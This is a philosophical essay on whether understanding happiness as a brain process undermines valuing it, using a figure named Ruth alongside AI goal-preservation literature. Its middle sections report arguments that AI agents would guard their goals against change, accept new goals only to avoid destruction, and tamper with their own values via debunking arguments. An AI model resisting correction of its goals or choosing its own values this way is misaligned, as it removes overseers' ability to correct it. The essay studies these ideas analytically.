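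Ruth could be cautious in the same way. Suppose somebody predicted that after another thousand years of reflection she would no longer value happiness, for reasons she can't yet follow. She might avoid staking everything on happiness, but it would be rash to take a drug that permanently removed her capacity for it. Yudkowsky says that in ordinary life we shouldn't claim to know what a friend really wants beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.

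Yudkowsky also addresses the argument from mechanism in the essay. He notes that whatever a person says we should care about, there is a physical explanation of why her brain produced the statement. He writes that "this does not devalue" the thing she cares about, and that confusion on this point leads people to feel existential emptiness for no good reason. He asserts this more than he argues for it, but his point about physical explanations applies equally to statements that dismiss happiness, as James told the medical materialists.

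Yudkowsky also doesn't think that people must obey their extrapolated volition. He says that if he disagreed with humanity's extrapolated volition, he would not be obliged to change his mind, because that volition would have no moral authority. So even if Ruth found out that a better-informed version of herself would stop wanting happiness, she would still have to ask why that version would stop wanting it.

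### Whether learning serves our goals or replaces them

Alexander Kruel objected in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011) that a person may not "really" have a set of values that learning could uncover. He compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill animals and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules will eventually go blank. In other circumstances, the hunter might have become a vegetarian mathematician, but it would be odd to say that he had wanted to do mathematics all along.

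Kruel thinks that knowledge and clear reasoning change what people want, though people usually think of them as tools for getting what they already want. A man who studies to feed his tribe might end up wanting to abolish poverty in a country he had never heard of. Kruel's other example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. A player who tends to cooperate might study game theory and then start betraying people. Kruel asks whether the theory helped this player achieve a goal or replaced it with another.

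A commenter answered that the player was merely confused. If he cared about the other player, he still had a reason to cooperate, and game theory should change his mind only by showing him a better way to get what he already wanted. This is plausible if the player read in a textbook that betrayal is "rational" and took the word as an order. Ruth may have done something similar if she took "only a brain process" to mean "worthless". But the reply doesn't cover a student who understands game theory perfectly and, after months of thinking about opponents, comes to care less about them. He would have lost a goal without making any mistake in his reasoning.

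Kruel also says that you wouldn't watch a film you already knew. Suppose Ruth's brother sees a thriller and loves it, but has no wish to see it again because he now knows who the murderer is. If we decided whether Ruth should see it by asking what she would want if she knew everything about it, we would get the wrong answer, because she would know the ending and wouldn't want to go.

Another commenter replied that in coherent extrapolated volition, as in Railton's theory, the better-informed self advises the earlier one and need not share its wants. A person may well recommend a film that he has no desire to watch again. Ruth's brother can tell her to go and refuse to tell her how it ends. He would have no wish to see the film again whether it was good or dull, but he would advise her to stay at home if it was dull.

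The comparison with happiness is imperfect. Ruth's brother lost interest in the thriller because he had got what he wanted from it, but Ruth can be happy on Tuesday and still want to be happy on Wednesday. Her course was also more like learning how a projector works than seeing the film, and people who understand projectors still go to the cinema.

An adviser knows something that the person taking the advice doesn't, but Ruth has already finished her course, so the best she can do is imagine advising someone else. If her niece asked whether to look for a life that would make her happy, Ruth might say yes without hesitating. She would then have to explain why the facts about nerve cells should count against happiness in her own life but not in her niece's, when both have the same kind of brain.

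Ruth might instead hesitate because her doubts extend to everybody's happiness. In that case the film example can't help her, because her brother recommends the thriller for the enjoyment it will give her. If an adviser had stopped valuing enjoyment, Kruel would ask whether learning had corrected the adviser or only replaced one of her goals. The adviser's new recommendations wouldn't answer that question. Ruth would need to see the argument that changed the adviser's mind and check whether it depended on anything besides premise 2.

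## 2008 to 2026: agents that can change their own goals

Suppose Ruth could take a pill that removed her desire for happiness and left her other desires unchanged, instead of waiting for an argument to persuade her. Computer scientists have studied similar choices because a program that can rewrite its own code could also rewrite its own goals. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all such systems would protect their goals from change.

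A system deciding whether to change its goal doesn't have the new goal yet, so it has to decide by the old one. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them, its future self will work against what it wants now, so it has good reason to guard against the arsonist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012, including "goal-content integrity" on a short list of things that nearly any intelligent agent would pursue, whatever it ultimately wanted.

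In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe a machine that makes paperclips and considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks. The machine will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and keeping the old goal will probably lead to more. It can work this out without judging whether paperclips are worth having. They conclude that a rational agent should change its goals if and only if it expects the change to serve its current goals better.

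### Scoring a change by present values

A utility function is a formula that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Suppose Ruth cares only about happiness and achievement, each measured from 0 to 100, and her present utility function is 0.6 × happiness + 0.4 × achievement. She compares her life if she keeps her desire for happiness with two guesses about her life if she takes the pill.

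| Option | Happiness | Achievement | Score by her present values | Score by achievement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the desire | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Take the pill and become much less happy | 20 | 80 | 44 | 80 |
| Take the pill and become slightly less happy | 45 | 80 | 59 | 80 |

If the pill would make her much less happy, she should refuse it, because taking it scores 44 (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80) and keeping the desire scores 50. If it would make her only slightly less happy, she should take it, because taking it then scores 59. With achievement at 80, the two choices are equally good if her happiness would be 30. If she doesn't know which of the two losses to expect, she should take the pill when she thinks the smaller one is more than 40 per cent likely.

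After taking the pill, Ruth would value only achievement. She would score her new life at 80 and her old one at 50, and she would be glad she had changed, even if she were much less happy. But her approval would be poor evidence that she had chosen well, because the pill produced it. A pill that made her care only about collecting bottle tops would also leave her glad she had taken it.

The formula includes Ruth's happiness and achievements, but nothing about nerve cells. Neuroscience could change the numbers in the table, for example by showing that people who take the pill usually end up at 20 rather than 45, but it could change the 0.6 only if she cared about something the formula leaves out.

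### Agreeing to lose a desire

When the pill scores 59, Ruth's desire for happiness counts against taking the pill, but her desire for achievement outweighs it. In other cases, the desire for happiness can itself be a reason to weaken or lose that desire. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes Kate, a writer who thinks that whatever makes her happiest is best for her. Yet her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, and she often works until she collapses and becomes depressed. If she cared less about the books, she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. So by her own theory, it is better for her to have a desire that sometimes makes her act against her happiness.

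A person who at first wanted happiness most could therefore have good reason to make herself more like Kate. Mill thought that most people would be happier if they fixed their minds on something else. Neither she nor Mill would have to value happiness less, since happiness is the reason for the change.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to his argument. An agent might have an odd goal about its own goals, such as wanting its stored utility function to be zero for as long as possible. Its goals might also take up so much memory that it would do better to delete the parts it never uses. He finds the third exception more interesting and credits it to Carl Shulman. An agent could deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and letting them see that it had done so.

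Miller and colleagues explain why such changes can benefit the agent that makes them. Suppose a machine promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, rewarding her would only leave it worse off, so she expects it to break its promise and treats it badly from the start. Both would be better off if the machine gave itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. This works only if Alice can observe the change and the machine cares how she treats it. A machine that had become far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make such a change.

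Ruth could face the same problem with her brother. He might want to share a house with her but suspect that she would move out as soon as his company depressed her. If happiness is all she cares about, he is probably right. If she came to care about him for his own sake, and he could see that she did, they might share the house and both be happier.

Some agents accept a new goal only because the alternative is worse. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the examples of a very poor system that lets a marketer pay it to promote his products and a defeated system that accepts partly new goals to avoid destruction. A successor that keeps some of the defeated system's old goals serves those goals better than no successor would.

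*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on goals that accept updates, defines when a goal gives an agent an incentive to change that goal. We use the present goal to score the future in which the agent changes its goal, and cap that score at the one it would get by keeping the goal. If the cap affects which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to change. In Ruth's case, the cap is 50. It doesn't affect the score of 44, so she had no incentive to take the pill that would make her much less happy. It lowers 59 to 50, which makes taking the milder pill and refusing it equally good, so she did have an incentive to take that one. The definition measures what she would gain by losing the desire, not whether the desire was a mistake.

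### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve her goals, even when changing them would score badly by her current goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Omohundro's argument uses only means-rationality. But an agent who gives up a goal no longer has it, so she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

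In one example from Southan and his co-authors, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night, she gives the goal up, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. She did not fail on Monday, when nobody had offered her any, or on Tuesday, when she no longer had the goal. Southan and his co-authors claim only that giving up a goal is not instrumentally irrational, and don't predict that agents will do it.

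In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts another example, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that it is irrational for her to decide not to press it, because when she decides, she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one. Southan replies that by the time she fails to finish the wall, a blue wall will no longer be her goal, so the failure doesn't matter to her.

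Parfit noticed that some desires depend on their own persistence. If I want to go for a swim when the moon rises, I may want this only on condition that I still feel like it then. Ronya's desire for cake is probably like this, and it seems sensible for her to drop it. But my desire to avoid agony next week doesn't depend on my continuing to have it, so I don't want a pill that will stop me minding about next week and leave the agony as it was. Ruth's desire to be happy on Friday seems closer to this one, since a walk can please her on Friday whether or not she still regards happiness as a goal. If she takes the pill on Monday knowing that it will spoil Friday, the critic's objection applies to her.

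Southan also says in the discussion that a person can lower her own well-being by giving up a goal. Doing so would be a mistake about what is good for her, even if it broke no rule about means and ends. If happiness is part of Ruth's well-being, taking the pill could be this kind of mistake, which a machine with no well-being could not make.

Another commenter considers agents that judge each future by the goals they will have in it. Such an agent would immediately change its goals to ones that are very easy to satisfy. For example, if Ruth made it her only goal that the sea stay salty, she would achieve it completely every day without doing anything. This is a reason to judge a change of goals by the goals one has when making it, though that method also gives people with bad goals a reason to keep them.

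These arguments are about goals that an agent decides to keep or drop, but goals can also change without a decision. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes goal persistence as the ability to sustain goals through distracting conversation until one completes them, revises them or lets them expire. It claims that current language models mostly lack this ability because they rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt. Ruth might similarly lose her desire for happiness by spending every evening with friends who make fun of it, without ever judging that she would be better off without the desire.

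### Reasoning about ends

*AI prediction case study 5* points out that Omohundro assumes AIs will restate their goals as a utility function. He relies on a theorem showing that others can exploit agents whose choices don't fit any such function. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste all her petrol driving in circles. Ruth has never actually given happiness a weight of 0.6, and she can avoid such circles without having decided exactly how much achievement would make up for a lost hour of happiness. She may have to work out what she values while making the choice.

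Hume would deny that we can reason about final ends as well as means, but two works from 1994 argue that we can.

Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, argues that we often revise an end by making it more specific. Suppose Ruth wants to be happy and also wants to look after her brother, and the two conflict. She might decide that the happiness she wants is the kind she can have without neglecting him. Her revised aim fits better with her other ends, and she can give her reasons for the change without treating happiness as a means to something else.

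In "Choosing Ends", David Schmidtz calls an end maieutic, from the Greek word for midwifery, if we achieve it by acquiring other ends. For example, a student may want a career to devote himself to. He chooses medicine over music and comes to care about curing people for its own sake. He chose this final end for a reason, but he doesn't cure people in order to have a career.

Ruth may have chosen happiness because she wanted something to organize her life around. If so, she can ask whether it still serves that purpose. Happiness has seemed arbitrary to her since her course, and she may find it hard to organize a life around something that seems arbitrary, even if it isn't. This could give her a reason to centre her life on something else, such as painting. It would not be a reason to think that happiness is worthless, and the reason would disappear if she found the flaw in premise 2 of the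 argument from mechanism (that the output of a physical process isn't worth having for its own sake).

Omohundro could accept all this and say that Ruth is only using some of her present values to adjust others. Richardson judges a revision partly by how well it fits her other ends, and Schmidtz's student already wanted something to live for. Their disagreement with Omohundro is clearer if an agent can have reasons that don't depend on anything she already wants. In a reply to critics, Joseph Raz argues that having a goal does not by itself provide a reason to pursue it. If he is right, the weight of 0.6 that Ruth gives happiness can't settle whether she should take the pill.

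*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, and that working out the means is just finding out facts. On this view, once Ruth knows which bus goes to the beach, her only practical question is whether she wants to go there.

### Choosing a life one cannot yet imagine

The table also depends on Ruth being able to predict how good her life would be after the pill. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't do this for some of our most important choices. She imagines a chance to become a vampire. People who have become vampires say they love it, but no human can know beforehand what it is like. Becoming one would also change what a person cares about. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this.

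Ruth has wanted to be happy for as long as she can remember, so she may not be able to imagine life without that desire well enough to give it a value. If the pill would also make her much less happy, she doesn't know whether to use her present values or her later ones. By her present values, keeping the desire scores 50 and losing it scores 44. By her later values, keeping it would score 50 and losing it 80. Kruel raises a similar objection to extrapolated volition, that learning may replace our goals instead of serving them.

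Paul suggests that a person facing such a choice can ask whether she wants to discover what her new life and new self would be like. This question may help someone deciding whether to have a child. It is less helpful to Ruth, because she would be deciding whether to keep her desire for happiness on the basis of curiosity, and she needs to know why she should decide that way. She could also learn something about the new life beforehand by asking people who stopped caring about happiness how they live and whether they still enjoy their food and their friends. She wouldn't learn exactly what it is like to be them, but she might learn enough to reject a pill that leaves most people miserable.

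The pill is therefore riskier than a trial, in which Ruth could spend a year putting a difficult project first and then decide whether to go on. The trial might change her too, but probably more slowly, and she would have more chance to notice.

### When a goal no longer fits the world

So far, Ruth has at least known what she meant by happiness. An agent can also learn so much about the world that it no longer knows how to apply its old goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. It occurs when the agent's goal is not well defined in its new model, or ontology, of the world. He imagines a machine that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear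 at all. The machine must work out what its goal means in the new model before it can make plans.

De Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. In his example, an agent in a corridor believes it has four squares. She can step left or right, she can see whether she is at the left end, the right end or neither, and she wants to stand at the right end. Then she learns that the corridor has five squares.

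De Blanc's program maps each of the five squares to one or more of the four, using probabilities, and maps the four back to the five in the same way. The maps are good if the agent can use either model to imitate the other. For example, if she translates her position into the four-square model, uses that model to predict the result of a step to the right, and translates the result back, she should get nearly what the five-square model predicts. The two models' predictions of what she will see should also match. The program measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It starts with random maps and improves them by small changes.

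In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the new middle square with each of the old middle squares with a probability of about one half. In the old model, the right end had a value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0. The same is therefore true in the new model, so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would have advised.

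### Translating happiness into brain states

We can use the same idea for happiness. Suppose Ruth's old model has only two states, happy (worth 10) and unhappy (worth 0). Her new model has four brain states, and she has worked out how likely each is to count as happy. To find the value of a brain state, she multiplies the value of each old state by its probability and adds the results.

| Brain state | Probability that it counts as happy | Value |
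|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 10 |
| B | 0.8 | 10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 8 |
| C | 0.3 | 10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 3 |
| D | 0 | 10 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |

She can now plan in the new terms. If a walk is certain to put her in state B, and an evening out is equally likely to put her in A or D, the walk is worth 8 and the evening out is worth 5.

The calculation uses the 10 from Ruth's old values without testing it. If she has already decided to go on valuing happiness, she can use the calculation to do so once she describes the world in terms of brain states. Someone who thought happiness was worth nothing could use the same probabilities and get four zeros.

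It also assumes that Ruth knows the probabilities. De Blanc calls his method of finding them ad hoc. He defined it only for models with a finite number of states, and it would take far too much computing for large models, which surely include any realistic model of a brain.

The number 0.8 is also ambiguous. It might mean that Ruth is 80 per cent sure that state B is happiness, or that B is definitely a mild kind of happiness, about four-fifths as pleasant as A. She may treat these cases differently. If she is unsure, another experiment could show that B is worth 10 or nothing, but if B is mild happiness, more experiments won't change its value of 8. A model with only two states can't represent this difference.

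De Blanc mentions that defining an agent's goal in terms of its perceptions would avoid ontological crises altogether, since its perceptions don't change when its theory does. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build a machine usually care about its effects on the world, and it may learn to manipulate its own signals. But happiness is a feeling, and that feeling is what Ruth cares about. If she can recognize it when it occurs, she doesn't need a list of brain states before she decides to go for a walk. She would still need something like a list to judge whether a crab, or a patient who can't speak, is happy.

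### When there is no translation

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, suggests that people may already face an ontological crisis over happiness and suffering. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house and whose model of the world contains coins, sofas and pets. A prankster replaces that model with particle physics, and the robot crashes because it can't find any coins in a list of particles. Dai says that people also treat the amount of pain someone feels as a label attached to that person. Physics contains no such labels, and nobody can yet say exactly which arrangements of particles are pain.

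In practice, he says, we keep our old picture and consult physics only when we need it. He calls this clever but doubts that it will work in a future with many unfamiliar kinds of mind. He also thinks we should take seriously the possibility that "the solution set may just be null", meaning that no acceptable translation exists. People will want a principled translation because they dislike arbitrary moral choices, but the picture of the world that evolution gave them may be too untidy to have one.

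Some of his readers saw no crisis. One said he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Another suggested that we already have a translation, because the world affects our minds and our minds judge the result. If Ruth's brain enters a certain state and she finds it pleasant, she has connected the state with her value without doing any physics. This works well for her own walks, but it helps her less with another reader's question about when a fetus begins to feel pain that matters.

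A different reply was that the problem has too many solutions. Suppose two translations predict Ruth's behaviour and feelings equally well. They agree about A and D, but one gives B a value of 8 and C a value of 3, while the other reverses these values. Ruth can't choose between B and C until she has chosen a translation, and neither the brain data nor her old idea of happiness favours one. This would give her a reason to stop caring about the difference between B and C, or to choose between them using something else she values. It would not affect her preference for A over D.

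One reader thought elimination was a harder problem than reduction. Coins aren't fundamental in physics, but the robot could in principle identify them by grouping particles in the right way. If Ruth had wanted only the felt quality that illusionists reject, no arrangement of particles would correspond to it. A translation that assigned the value of that quality to some brain state would then have replaced her goal.

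LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagrees, because the former believer can remove God from her picture of the world and keep the rest. But a reader pointed out that if someone had derived every duty from God's commands, removing God would leave her with no duties at all. How serious the loss is depends on how much else relied on what was lost. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers for usually choosing examples in which it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. De Blanc's corridor is certainly one of these, so his success with it doesn't show that the case of happiness will be as easy to resolve.

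### Agents that revise their values after a debunking argument

An agent may also change its values because of an argument about where they came from. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what would happen if powerful AI systems took evolutionary debunking arguments seriously. They don't assume the arguments are sound, since a system could change its values in response to an unsound one.

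Hiding the arguments from a system probably wouldn't help. The premises are scattered through any large collection of text, and a capable system could put them together for itself. If it noticed that someone had removed the arguments, it might infer that they were good enough to justify changing its goals. Teaching it to accept some of the arguments is also risky. If it learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, it might also reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

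Dale and Saad call another danger value tampering. A system might prefer values that are easier to satisfy and look for debunking arguments that would move it towards them. Each argument might be respectable on its own, but the system would still have chosen which values to end up with. People can do this too. If Ruth has just been offered a well-paid job inland, she may find herself reading a lot about the evolution of pleasure and nothing about the evolution of ambition. Wanting to find the arguments doesn't make them worse, but she should examine her interest in success just as closely before she lets it replace her interest in happiness.

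Dale and Saad think a powerful system should err on the side of changing its values too little, as long as people can correct it later. A wrong change could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a system that is already dangerous would not become safe by responding correctly to one argument. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes but must not adopt a goal that would destroy her future.

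Dale and Saad therefore suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument that misled one member might fail to persuade another. As a test, they propose telling the members that the belief that early death is bad has a discreditable evolutionary origin, then asking them to vote on whether to kill a person, who is in fact imaginary, for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would block the killing in a parliament that required consensus. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the proposal assumes acting is riskier than waiting. A parliament that had already adopted a cruel policy might need just as much agreement to stop it.

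Ruth's choice is much less dangerous, but she has a similar reason to be cautious about a permanent pill. If she keeps her desire for happiness and later finds a good argument against it, she can give it up then. She might spend the years until then on the wrong things, but she can reduce that risk without taking the pill by giving more of her time to her brother and her work while she thinks.
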